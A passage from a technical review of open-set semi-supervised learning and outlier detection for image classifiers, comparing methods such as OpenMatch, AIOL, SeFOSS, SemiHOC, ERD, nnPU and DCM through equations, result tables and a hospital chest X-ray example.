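Outliers near the decision boundary do less damage, but they do it with or without batch normalisation because they shift the boundary. When they make up half the unlabelled pool, the classifier is less accurate than if it had been trained on the labelled data alone.

To remedy this, Zhao and colleagues group the pool images into clusters and learn cluster weights that reduce the classifier's error on a clean labelled validation set. They also use these weights to calculate the batch's mean and standard deviation. With this change, accuracy was 100% for both kinds of outliers and all three proportions. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the method gave about 10% higher accuracy than ordinary consistency training when 75% of the pool images showed clothing. The classifier had 100 labelled training images, and its performance was stable with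 as few as 25 validation images.

### OpenMatch: a detector for each class

Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021), in *OpenMatch*, try to keep outliers out of FixMatch altogether. Their network has an ordinary classifier and, for each known class, a separate detector that estimates the probability $p_k(x)$ that image $x$ belongs to class $k$. These are called one-vs-all classifiers, because each one learns to separate a single class from all the others. For a labelled image of class $y$, the training loss is

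$$L_{\text{ova}}(x,y)=-\log p_y(x)-\min_{k\neq y}\log\big(1-p_k(x)\big)$$

Suppose a labelled X-ray shows bacterial pneumonia, and the detectors for bacterial pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy lungs give it probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05. The minimum selects the tuberculosis detector because it gives the higher probability of the two that should reject the image. The loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or 0.73, and training lowers it by raising the 0.8 and reducing the 0.4.

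To judge a new image, OpenMatch takes the classifier's most probable class and uses only that class's detector. If the detector's probability is below 0.5, OpenMatch rejects the image as an outlier. The detector can catch outliers that the classifier assigns to a known class with high confidence. Class probabilities must add up to 1, so a viral pneumonia may get 0.9 for bacterial pneumonia simply because it looks even less like tuberculosis or a healthy lung. The bacterial detector's probability isn't part of that sum, so it could be 0.3 for the same image. The hospital also doesn't have to choose a threshold, because the cut-off is fixed at 0.5, but this cut-off doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

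With few labels, these detectors are unreliable on the pool. OpenMatch therefore takes two random crops of each pool image, $x'$ and $x''$, and penalises differences between the detectors' outputs:

$$L_{\text{oc}}(x)=2\sum_k\big(p_k(x')-p_k(x'')\big)^2$$

Saito and colleagues call this soft consistency because it doesn't round the probabilities to yes or no. If the bacterial detector gives two crops of a viral X-ray 0.45 and 0.65, the loss pulls the two numbers together, whichever side of 0.5 is correct. A hard pseudo-label would require choosing a side, and that choice is unreliable for an outlier because it has no labelled images nearby. However, OpenMatch also adds a weaker loss that pushes every detector's output towards 0 or 1, and soft consistency is meant to make the direction of that push correct more often.

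After ten of the 512 training rounds, OpenMatch begins to select the pool images that its detectors accept, and it updates the selection every round. FixMatch trains only on these images, but the two detector losses still include the rejected ones.

The table shows the results on test images that were not in the pool. The outliers among them come from the same unknown classes as the outliers in the pool. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the known classes are the six animals and the unknown classes are the four vehicles. ImageNet-30 is a set of 30 ImageNet classes.

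| ID data | Known / unknown classes | Labels per known class | Classification error | AUROC, labels only | AUROC, OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 50 | 10.4% | 0.639 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 100 | 7.1% | 0.647 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 400 | 5.9% | 0.768 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55 / 45 | 50 | 27.7% | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 / 20 | 50 | 33.4% | 0.703 | 0.862 |
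| ImageNet-30 | 20 / 10 | 130 | 10.4% | 0.803 | 0.964 |

The best earlier method had an error of 20.3% with 50 labels per class on CIFAR-10. However, Saito and colleagues also used 50 labelled validation images per class to tune the methods, so the experiment with 300 training labels used 600 labels in total.

Soft consistency and FixMatch both improve detection. With 50 labels per class on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was about 0.605 without either, 0.813 with soft consistency and 0.993 with both. FixMatch had mixed effects when trained on the whole pool rather than on the samples the detectors selected. It lowered the AUROC from 0.647 to 0.604 on CIFAR-10 with 100 labels per class, but raised it from 0.803 to 0.886 on ImageNet-30, where the outliers were already easier to detect.

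Saito and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 model with 100 labels per class on four datasets that weren't in the pool. Its average AUROC was 0.950, compared with 0.916 for a network trained on all the ID labels without a pool. Some of these test images may contain the resizing artefacts described in the previous section, but OpenMatch also reached 0.958 on CIFAR-100, which has no such artefacts. On photographs of flowers, however, the ImageNet-30 model scored 0.808, compared with 0.882 for the fully supervised one.

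### AIOL: training on suspected outliers

Adaptive In-Out-aware Learning (AIOL), Sun and Wang's own method, selects probable outliers as well as probable ID images, and trains on both. It has no separate detector and relies on the classifier's confidence, which it adjusts with a temperature $T$. If $z_i$ is the network's raw output for class $i$, the probability of that class is

$$q_i(x,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

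A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a two-class classifier has confidence 0.999 on an ID image and 0.98 on an outlier. The gap between them is 0.019 at $T=1$. At $T=3$ the confidences are 0.909 and 0.785, so the gap grows to 0.124, but at $T=10$ it shrinks to 0.070. Sun and Wang prove that, for two classes, raising $T$ above 1 widens the gap up to a limit that depends on the two confidences. This holds only if the confidences start high, a condition missing from the theorem as printed. If they are 0.7 and 0.6, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 cuts the gap from 0.10 to 0.05. However, Sun and Wang argue that trained networks are usually very confident.

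In every round, AIOL resets the temperature to the value at which the class probabilities best fit a labelled ID validation set. During the first 80% of training, it computes the softened probabilities for a slightly altered copy of each pool image and trains the classifier to predict them for a distorted copy. The classifier therefore stays uncertain about ambiguous images, whereas FixMatch would train it towards one class as soon as its confidence passed the threshold.

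In the last 20% of training, AIOL sorts the pool. It fits two bell curves to the pool images' confidences, one for probable ID images and one for probable outliers, and calculates the average confidence of each group. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.5, AIOL treats images above 0.9 as ID and those below 0.5 as outliers, and leaves out the rest. It trains the classifier to predict a single class for each selected ID image. For the selected outliers, it maximises entropy, training the classifier to give all classes equal probability. A viral X-ray in this group would ideally get a probability of one third for each known diagnosis.

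Outliers in the pool may not resemble the ones that appear later, so AIOL trains on distorted versions of the selected images. It also blends each one with another pool image, a technique called mixup. The original image always keeps at least half the weight, so blending is less likely to turn an ID image into an outlier or the reverse.

The table gives the AUROC on seen outliers, followed by the average on unseen ones. Each ID class had 100 labels, which makes 1,000 for the full CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for the full CIFAR-100. In the rows marked "held-out classes", ID data and outliers come from the same dataset.

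| ID data | Outliers in the pool | UOOD | FixMatch | AIOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.984 / 0.837 | 0.446 / 0.854 | 0.999 / 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.973 / 0.577 | 0.402 / 0.932 | 1.000 / 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.590 / 0.516 | 0.768 / 0.907 | 0.947 / 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | Held-out classes | 0.735 / 0.578 | 0.394 / 0.914 | 0.938 / 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 0.961 / 0.844 | 0.473 / 0.726 | 0.997 / 0.900 |
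| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.993 / 0.693 | 0.250 / 0.771 | 1.000 / 0.774 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.798 / 0.700 | 0.604 / 0.780 | 0.800 / 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100 | Held-out classes | 0.922 / 0.823 | 0.391 / 0.732 | 0.977 / 0.889 |

AIOL beats UOOD and FixMatch in every row, but with CIFAR-100 as ID data its lead nearly disappears in two cases. UOOD scores almost the same on seen outliers from CIFAR-10, and FixMatch comes close on unseen outliers after training with house numbers. Sun and Wang point out that house numbers are plain images with little variety to learn from.

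They also added AIOL's components one at a time, using held-out CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. Consistency training without a raised temperature lowered the AUROC on seen outliers from 0.755 to 0.592, and adding the adaptive temperature raised it to 0.897. Training on selected ID images and outliers raised it further to 0.966, but lowered the AUROC on unseen outliers from 0.843 to 0.836. Adding distortion and blending then raised the AUROC on unseen outliers to 0.889.

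The number of labels made little difference in the one setting where Sun and Wang varied it. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and ImageNet photographs in the pool, 250 labels gave an AUROC of 0.998 on seen outliers and 0.961 on unseen ones, compared with 0.993 and 0.970 for 4,000 labels. But AIOL needed far more than 250 labels, because the validation set used to choose the temperature contained 1,000 labelled images, 10% of the test set.

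On CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, with the same network design and 100 training labels per class, AIOL reached an AUROC of 0.938 and OpenMatch reached 0.997. OpenMatch trained for four times as many steps, so the difference may not come from the methods themselves.

### Excluding suspected outliers or training on them

OpenMatch is based on the assumption that pseudo-labelled outliers damage the classifier. In Saito and colleagues' experiments, FixMatch had an error of 29.8% with 100 labels per class on CIFAR-10, hardly better than the 30.5% of a network trained without the unlabelled pool. In Sun and Wang's experiments, however, FixMatch classified ID images more accurately than AIOL in six of eight settings, even though its AUROC on seen outliers was usually below 0.5.

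Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision*, found the same pattern. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels and CIFAR-100 images as outliers in the pool, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy on ID classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 54.5% | 0.62 |
| FixMatch | 92.7% | 0.66 |
| OpenMatch | 92.2% | 0.93 |
| SeFOSS | 91.5% | 0.90 |

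FixMatch had the highest accuracy in nearly all of their CIFAR experiments. Wallin and colleagues think that earlier papers got worse results because they changed its settings, for instance by training it for fewer steps. Using 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, they also varied the share of outliers in the pool. FixMatch's accuracy didn't drop significantly while outliers made up less than 40% of the pool, but its AUROC fell quickly as soon as there were any. MixMatch, an older method that blends images, lost accuracy sooner. The older methods that Zhao and colleagues tested may also be more fragile than FixMatch, so the harm they measured may not apply to it.

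If the hospital only wanted to diagnose known diseases, these results would give it little reason to filter the pool. But it also wants to find the viral cases, and FixMatch trains the model to classify them as something else with high confidence.

SeFOSS, Wallin and colleagues' method, learns from every pool image without assigning most of them a class. It trains the network so that the features of a heavily distorted copy of an image, after a simple transformation, point in the same direction as those of a slightly altered copy. The network can therefore learn about lungs from a viral X-ray without assigning it a disease. After an initial phase, SeFOSS gives pseudo-labels to images that look clearly ID and trains the network to give clear outliers a higher outlier score. It uses the uncertain images only to train the features.

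The score that SeFOSS uses to sort the images is the free energy, computed from the raw outputs $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for the $K$ classes:

$$s(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{z_i}$$

Class probabilities depend only on the differences between the outputs, but the energy score also depends on their size. Two images with outputs of (8, 3, 2) and (4, −1, −2) both have a top-class probability of 0.991, but their energies are −8.01 and −4.01, so the second image counts as more of an outlier. SeFOSS sets its thresholds from the median and spread of the energies on the labelled images, so it needs no labelled outliers for this step.

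In an experiment with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, most of the benefit came from learning features on the whole pool, which doesn't require assigning each image a class. This alone gave 93.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90. Adding pseudo-labels and training on suspected outliers changed these figures to 93.7% and 0.92.

In *SSB*, Fan, Kukleva and colleagues go further and train the classifier on all confident pseudo-labels, even wrong ones. They argue that filters like OpenMatch's discard many ID images along with the outliers. They find that keeping all confident pseudo-labels improves the classifier's accuracy, and suggest that many outliers act as natural variations of the known classes they resemble. Training this way would normally damage detection, because the classifier draws outliers towards known classes while the detector tries to separate them. SSB therefore inserts a small network between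 the shared features and each of the two tasks, so that each task can transform the features in its own way.

SSB also trains its detectors on the unlabelled pool. If a class's detector gives an image a probability below 0.01, SSB uses the image as a negative example for that class. These labels are more reliable than ordinary pseudo-labels because it's easier to tell that an X-ray doesn't show tuberculosis than to tell what it does show. But they may help least with the images a detector is most likely to accept wrongly. Suppose a viral case gets 0.002 from the tuberculosis detector and 0.3 from the bacterial one. SSB uses it to train the tuberculosis detector, which already rejects it, but not the bacterial detector, which is more likely to accept it.

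With filtering, a poor detector can also spoil the rest of training. On CIFAR-100, Wallin and colleagues found that OpenMatch often performed well and then collapsed. They could avoid this by keeping the version that did best on a validation set, but that set used 5,000 labelled images (50 per class), twice as many as the 2,500 in the training set. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers, OpenMatch then reached 63.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.86. SeFOSS didn't collapse, so it could use the 5,000 images for training, and it reached 76.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.83. OpenMatch also failed to detect images of pure noise, with an average AUROC of 0.42, even though its unlabelled pool included noise.

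### SemiHOC: assigning unknown inputs to a broader category

A doctor would find "pneumonia of unknown type" more useful than "unfamiliar image". *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, from January 2026, introduces SemiHOC, a method that arranges the known classes in a tree and places each outlier at the most specific category that fits. The hospital's tree might first separate healthy lungs from infections, then divide infections into tuberculosis and pneumonia, with bacterial pneumonia below pneumonia. Viral pneumonia has no class of its own in this tree, so it belongs at the pneumonia node.

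Ordinary pseudo-labels work badly here because, when the model places an image at a broader category, its confidence is a poor guide to whether that exact category is right. But in 59% of these predictions, the category is either correct or too general, so the image belongs somewhere within the predicted branch. SemiHOC therefore uses subtree pseudo-labels, which assign an image only to a branch of the tree. It adds up the probabilities of a category and everything below it, and assigns the label if the total exceeds 0.95.

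Suppose the model gives a viral X-ray a probability of 0.50 for bacterial pneumonia, 0.46 for another pneumonia, 0.02 for tuberculosis, 0.01 for another infection and 0.01 for healthy lungs. No single category reaches the 0.95 threshold, but the pneumonia branch totals 0.96 and the infection branch 0.99, so the image receives both labels. SemiHOC has a separate classifier for each level of the tree. This X-ray trains the classifiers that recognise infections and pneumonia, but not the one that would have to label it bacterial.

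As training continues, the model becomes overconfident and pushes outliers too far down the tree. The viral case might reach 0.95 for bacterial pneumonia in round 150. SemiHOC reports that correct labels for a category mostly arrive early, while most wrong ones arrive later. It therefore uses age-gating, which counts how many images receive each label for the first time in each round. Once this count falls below a small fraction of its peak, SemiHOC accepts no new images for that category. The viral X-ray would keep its pneumonia label but not gain the bacterial one. In a test on iNaturalist19, a dataset of plant and animal photographs, settings that accepted about 80% of all label assignments accepted only about 10% of the wrong ones.

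SemiHOC's main measure is the average number of steps in the tree between the predicted and the correct category, with ID images and outliers counting equally, so lower is better. The last column gives the results for a model trained on every ID label but without the pool.

| Dataset | Known classes | 10 labels per class | 20 labels per class | 50 labels per class | All ID labels, no pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
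| iNaturalist19 | 721 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| iNaturalist21, birds | 839 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet subset | 518 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

On iNaturalist19, SemiHOC needs only 20 labels per class to match the fully supervised model. With 721 classes, that is up to 14,420 labels instead of about 157,000. On the other two datasets, even 50 labels per class fall slightly short. The comparison favours SemiHOC in one respect, because its unlabelled pool contained the same unknown classes as the test set, while the fully supervised model was trained without outliers. Both models used features from DinoV2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images, whereas STEP and OpenMatch did not start from such a network.

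SemiHOC still has a lot of room for improvement. On iNaturalist19, a version given correct subtree labels for the whole pool reached 0.48. The paper lists separating outliers from uncertain ID images as an open problem, and it doesn't test outlier classes that are absent from the pool. The method also needs a tree that reflects what images look like. If two diseases have the same cause but look nothing alike on an X-ray, a branch based on causes won't help the model place a third disease.

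### When known classes are rare in the pool

In the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments described so far, the known classes are about equally common in the pool. A hospital's pool, by contrast, might contain a thousand images of healthy lungs for every image of tuberculosis. In *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026) study pools that contain unknown classes and in which the known classes are imbalanced, while the labelled data remain balanced. They found that common classes spread out in the feature space and squeeze the rare ones together, which produces poor pseudo-labels.

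In this setting, methods designed to handle outliers often classify ID images less accurately than methods that aren't. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes with ten labels each, FreeMatch, a successor to FixMatch that does not account for outliers, was 27.4% accurate. CaliMatch, a 2025 method that calibrates both its classifier and its outlier detector, was 15.2% accurate. This may be because a rare known class looks much like an unknown one, so the filter removes the images most useful for training the classifier.

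Yuan and colleagues' own method spreads the known classes evenly around a central point and pulls the most uncertain pool images towards the centre, away from every known class. With ten labels per class, it reached 71.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.3% for CaliMatch. On CIFAR-100 it reached 42.7%, about three points more than FixMatch, but on the ImageNet classes its 27.5% was almost the same as FreeMatch's result. These figures measure classification only, so they don't show how many outliers the method would catch.

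On CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, the even spacing raised accuracy on rare classes from 33% to 64%. But the method treats the most uncertain 10% of each batch as possible outliers, whatever the true share of outliers. In a week without the new disease, all of those images would come from known classes, and images of the rarest known diseases would probably be overrepresented.

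## Ensembles that disagree only on new classes: ERD

OpenMatch, AIOL and SemiHOC all try to tell the outliers in the pool from the ID images during training. ERD (ensembles with regularised disagreement) instead gives every pool image the same class label, even though most of these labels are wrong. Țifrea and colleagues designed it for the hospital scenario in the first section. ERD fine-tunes several copies of the hospital's trained classifier on the labelled data and the pool, using a different pool label for each copy. The labelled images of known diseases counteract the pool label, so the copies keep agreeing on those diseases. They end up disagreeing on the new disease because it has no labelled images.

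### How ERD works

Suppose the hospital makes three copies. For the first, it labels all of the week's X-rays healthy and trains on them together with the correctly labelled set. For the second, it labels them all bacterial pneumonia, and for the third, tuberculosis. It stops training each copy when its accuracy on a labelled validation set begins to fall. If there are more classes than copies, the hospital randomly chooses which labels to use.

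The outlier score is the average disagreement over all pairs of the $K$ copies:

$$s(x)=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac12\sum_{c}\big|p_i(c\mid x)-p_j(c\mid x)\big|$$

Here $p_i(c\mid x)$ is the probability that copy $i$ gives to class $c$. The score is 0 if all copies give the same probabilities and 1 if each copy gives probability 1 to a different class.

The table shows what the copies might predict for two X-rays. Each cell gives the probabilities of healthy lungs, bacterial pneumonia and tuberculosis, in that order.

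| Label given to the pool | Tuberculosis X-ray (ID) | Viral X-ray (outlier) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.10, 0.05, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 0.03, 0.12, 0.85 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 |

On the tuberculosis X-ray, the first two copies differ by 0.07, 0.07 and 0, and half the sum is 0.07. The other two pairs each give 0.13, so the score, which is the average over the three pairs, is 0.11. On the viral X-ray, the three pairs give 0.75, 0.75 and 0.65, for a score of 0.72.

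Ordinary ensembles often use the entropy of the averaged probabilities as the score. The averages for the viral X-ray are 0.30, 0.43 and 0.27. Every copy could give these same probabilities to a blurred X-ray of a known disease, which would then have the same entropy as the viral X-ray but a disagreement of 0. With five copies and six pairs of ID and outlier data, ERD's average AUROC was 0.94 with the disagreement score and 0.77 with the entropy score.

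### Why each copy has to stop early

One of Țifrea and colleagues' benchmarks splits CIFAR-10 in half. The first five classes, which include cats and deer, are ID, and the other five, which include dogs and horses, are outliers. Each ID class has about 4,000 labelled images, and the pool contains about 500 more of each, along with 2,500 outliers.

Suppose one copy trains with the whole pool labelled "cat". About 4,000 deer then have the right label, and 500 deer from the pool have the wrong one. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to memorise which deer came from the pool. The 2,500 outliers are also labelled "cat", but the original labelled set contains none of their classes, so the network can fit them with general rules such as "horses are cats".

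If training runs long enough, the network memorises the mislabelled deer too, and the copies begin to disagree on ID images. The network also starts to mistake new deer for cats, which lowers its validation accuracy. The hospital can therefore use labelled ID images alone to decide when to stop training, whereas UOOD needed known outliers. ERD trains for at least one pass through the data, because otherwise the untouched classifier might have the best validation accuracy.

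A copy usually needed only one pass to learn the arbitrary label on the outliers. Learning took longer on split CIFAR-10, because the outliers resemble ID images and the copy's existing predictions carry over to them. Validation accuracy began to fall after about eight passes, before the copies had learned the label on every outlier. Near outliers are therefore harder for ERD than far ones, even when the pool contains plenty of them.

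### The proposition and its assumptions

Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists in a simplified setting, a wide two-layer network trained from random weights by gradient descent on the squared error (Proposition 3.1). The labelled data and the relabelled pool must together form clusters of similar size, with every point close to its cluster's centre and clear gaps between clusters with different labels. Only a small share of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. Outliers may share a cluster with a known class only if the pool was given that class's label.

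Under these assumptions, with high probability, the network reaches the desired state after about

$$T \simeq \frac{\lVert C\rVert^2}{\lambda}$$

steps, where $C$ is the matrix of cluster centres and $\lambda$ measures how well the network can separate them. At that point it fits the labelled set, the outliers and the pool images for which the arbitrary label happens to be correct. It does not fit the wrong labels on the remaining ID images. The result also holds for new inputs close to a cluster centre, so it covers future patients who resemble those in the pool.

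The proposition doesn't cover the deep, pretrained networks that ERD uses in practice, or outliers unlike those in the pool. It assumes that clusters have similar sizes, which excludes rare outliers, and that there are gaps between them, which excludes a new disease that overlaps with a known one. The hospital also can't use the formula to decide when to stop, so ERD relies on validation accuracy.

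The limit on wrong labels is also strict. The conditions in the appendix imply that, with $m$ classes, wrong labels can make up at most $1/(4(m-1))$ of a cluster, which is 12.5% for three classes, 6.25% for five and 0.5% for fifty. In the split CIFAR-10 experiment, about 500 of the 4,500 images (11%) in each class other than the chosen one have the wrong label. The share is the same for split CIFAR-100, which has 50 ID classes. The proposition therefore doesn't cover either experiment, and the evidence that ERD works in these settings is only empirical.

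### Results on near outliers

For the full CIFAR-10, Țifrea and colleagues used 40,000 labelled images for training, 10,000 more for validation, and a pool of 5,000 ID images and 5,000 outliers. For the split datasets, they used half as many of each. They tested on separate images with the same share of outliers as the pool. On far outliers, such as house numbers with CIFAR-10 as ID data, ERD was almost perfect, but so was a classifier trained to separate ID data from the pool.

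The table gives the AUROC on near outliers. An asterisk marks methods that received information the hospital wouldn't have. UOOD received known outliers, and nnPU, a method explained below, received the true π. ERD has three networks, while the ordinary ensemble has five and doesn't use the pool.

| Dataset, split in half by class | Ordinary ensemble | UOOD* | nnPU* | ID-against-pool classifier | ERD |
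|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Of the methods in the table that use the pool, only ERD beats the ordinary ensemble on all three datasets. But it gains only 0.03 on CIFAR-100, even though half the pool consists of the same outliers used in the test. Its error rates also remain high. At a threshold that catches 95% of outliers, ERD wrongly flags 43% of ID images for CIFAR-10 and 59% for CIFAR-100.

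Training five copies from random weights, instead of fine-tuning them from an existing classifier, takes more computation but improved the scores somewhat, to 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100. A large network pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.90 on CIFAR-100 and 0.97 on CIFAR-10 without using the pool. Țifrea and colleagues attribute these scores to the pretraining data, which include the CIFAR classes. On split house numbers, which are unlike the pretraining data, the pretrained network scored 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the five-copy version of ERD.

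### Why the classifier that is optimal in theory does worse

Blanchard and colleagues' theorem implies that the best classifier of ID data against the pool is also the best outlier detector. On split CIFAR-10, this classifier would give every outlier a 100% probability of coming from the pool, if outliers and ID images don't overlap. It would give every ID image 11%, because 2,500 of the 22,500 ID images are in the pool. Any threshold between these values would separate the two groups perfectly.

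The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find this classifier from 25,000 images. The network can lower its training loss further by memorising individual ID images from the pool and scoring them 100% instead of 11%. What it memorises doesn't help it score new images, so new ID images can get high scores by accident. Țifrea and colleagues limited the memorising by stopping training early, as in ERD, but their validation set contained only ID images. A classifier that labels everything ID is perfectly accurate on such a set, so accuracy there is a poor guide to when the network has learned enough about outliers.

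A further reason, Țifrea and colleagues suggest, is that when the known classes are diverse, methods that treat them as one group tend to represent ID data and outliers indistinguishably. The classifier's drop from 0.85 with five ID classes to 0.66 with fifty is consistent with this. However, the classifier also trailed ERD by 0.14 on house numbers, which had only five ID classes. On the much simpler images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both methods averaged 0.98. ERD differs from the classifier in several ways, including its use of class labels, its pretrained starting point and its comparison of several networks, and these experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

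### nnPU: correcting for the ID images in the pool

Another way to improve an ID-against-pool classifier is to correct its loss for the ID images in the pool. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) introduced nnPU, which does this when π is known. For outlier detection, nnPU trains a single network $g$ to separate ID data from outliers, using only membership labels.

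Let $\ell_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the loss if the correct answer for $x$ is "ID", and $\ell_{\text{out}}(x)$ the loss if it is "outlier". The loss to minimise is

$$R(g)=(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ell_{\text{in}}]+\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ell_{\text{out}}]$$

The hospital has no labelled outliers from which to calculate the second term, but it can subtract the contribution of ID images from the pool's loss, much as Liu and colleagues do for the miss rate:

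$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ell_{\text{out}}]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell_{\text{out}}]-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ell_{\text{out}}]$$

Both terms on the right can be estimated from samples. The estimate is correct on average for any fixed network, but a flexible network can lower it during training by overfitting. Suppose π is 0.5, the loss is at most 1, and the network has memorised both samples, so that it classifies every pool image as an outlier and every labelled image as ID. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.5, which makes the estimated loss on outliers −0.5, even though the true loss can never be negative.

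nnPU replaces negative estimates with zero:

$$\tilde R(g)=(1-\pi)\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{in}}[\ell_{\text{in}}]+\max\!\big(0,\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{pool}}[\ell_{\text{out}}]-(1-\pi)\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{in}}[\ell_{\text{out}}]\big)$$

where the hats mark sample averages. During training, if the difference becomes negative on a small batch, nnPU takes a step that raises it again. Kiryo and colleagues prove that the error of the resulting detector approaches the lowest achievable as both samples grow, if the class of networks isn't too flexible.

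nnPU can work with relatively few labels. In one experiment, Kiryo and colleagues used 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 vehicles as the known class and all 50,000 training images, 60% of them animals, as the pool. nnPU did better than a network trained on 1,000 labelled vehicles and about 560 labelled animals. It also tolerated errors in π, although overestimating the share of outliers generally did more harm than underestimating it. On CIFAR-10, assuming 52% instead of the true 60% even gave the best result. This is the reverse of the threshold method of Liu and colleagues, where underestimating π breaks the guarantee.

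In Țifrea and colleagues' experiments, nnPU had 20 times as many labels and the true π, but its AUROC was only 0.61 on split CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the split puts cats and cars among the known classes and dogs and trucks among the outliers, so the easy distinction between animals and vehicles doesn't separate the two groups. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on nnPU to address class imbalance and such cases, where members of the labelled class in the pool are hard to separate from the rest.

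### Medical images

Țifrea and colleagues also tested ERD on a medical benchmark of chest X-rays and retinal images. ERD had an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. Most of the earlier methods used known outliers in training. However, the evaluation was transductive, and outliers made up half of the pool.

The average covers three kinds of outliers: images from a completely different domain, corrupted images, and images of diseases absent from the labelled data. The hospital in our example cares most about the third kind, on which every method did much worse. ERD still had the highest average, but its results varied widely. With five copies, its AUROC on unseen diseases was 0.77 in one collection of chest X-rays and 0.46 in another, about the same as guessing. The improvement from 0.85 to 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that ERD would find the viral pneumonia.

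### Changing the pool and the number of copies

ERD doesn't depend much on its settings. Two copies did as well as three on both CIFAR splits, and changing which labels the pool received hardly affected the AUROC. Fine-tuning took about six minutes with the copies running in parallel.

Shrinking the pool to 500 ID images and 500 outliers lowered the AUROC of five copies, measured on the pool itself, from 0.93 to 0.87 on split CIFAR-10 and from 0.80 to 0.79 on split CIFAR-100. Țifrea and colleagues also varied the share of outliers and found that ERD worked well over a broad range, but they advise against using it when outliers are particularly rare. If only 20 of the week's 1,000 X-rays show the new disease, the copies have few examples from which to learn a general rule, and validation accuracy may start to fall before they learn one.

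Another test used outliers from the same classes as the outliers in the pool, but with corruptions such as blur or noise. ERD's AUROC on split CIFAR-10 stayed above 0.9 on average. This suggests that ERD can cope with poor images of the new disease, but it doesn't show whether ERD would detect a second new disease absent from the pool.

ERD can also detect changes unrelated to new classes. CIFAR-10v2 is a later set of photographs of CIFAR-10's ten classes, intended to match the original. With CIFAR-10v2 images as the outliers, ERD had an AUROC of 0.76, or 0.91 when the copies started training from random weights. Țifrea and colleagues count this as a success because their goal in this test was to identify any shifted data. In the hospital, this sensitivity would cause false alarms on known diseases after a change of scanner.

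ERD is also unsuitable for detecting a new disease in real time. Its copies can score an X-ray as soon as it arrives, but they learn to disagree on a disease only after training on a pool that includes examples of it. The first patients with the disease would have to wait for the end-of-week search.

### A later test and a single-model successor

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, tested ERD with fewer outliers. They used the same CIFAR splits and 20,000 training labels, but their pool contained 2,500 ID images and 500 outliers, so π was about 17%. They also introduced DCM, which uses one network instead of ERD's several copies.

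DCM fine-tunes a trained classifier to predict the correct class on labelled images and equal probabilities for all classes on pool images. As in ERD, the labelled data counteract the wrong training signal on ID images. In their idealised analysis, where the same ID images appear in both sets, the best prediction for an ID image is

$$p_\lambda=\frac{p+\lambda/C}{1+\lambda}$$

where $p$ is the true class distribution, $C$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ is the weight on the pool's loss, which they set to 0.5. With three classes, the correct diagnosis of a tuberculosis X-ray gets a probability of 0.78. Only the pool's loss applies to a viral X-ray, so each diagnosis gets 0.33. The highest class probability therefore separates the two.

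The table gives averages over five runs. The false-alarm rates are for thresholds that catch 95% of outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: false alarms | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence, no pool | 0.757 | 78.6% | 0.754 | 68.8% |
| ID-against-pool classifier | 0.718 | 78.6% | 0.610 | 89.0% |
| ERD | 0.793 | 72.5% | 0.713 | 75.4% |
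| DCM | 0.812 | 66.0% | 0.743 | 67.3% |

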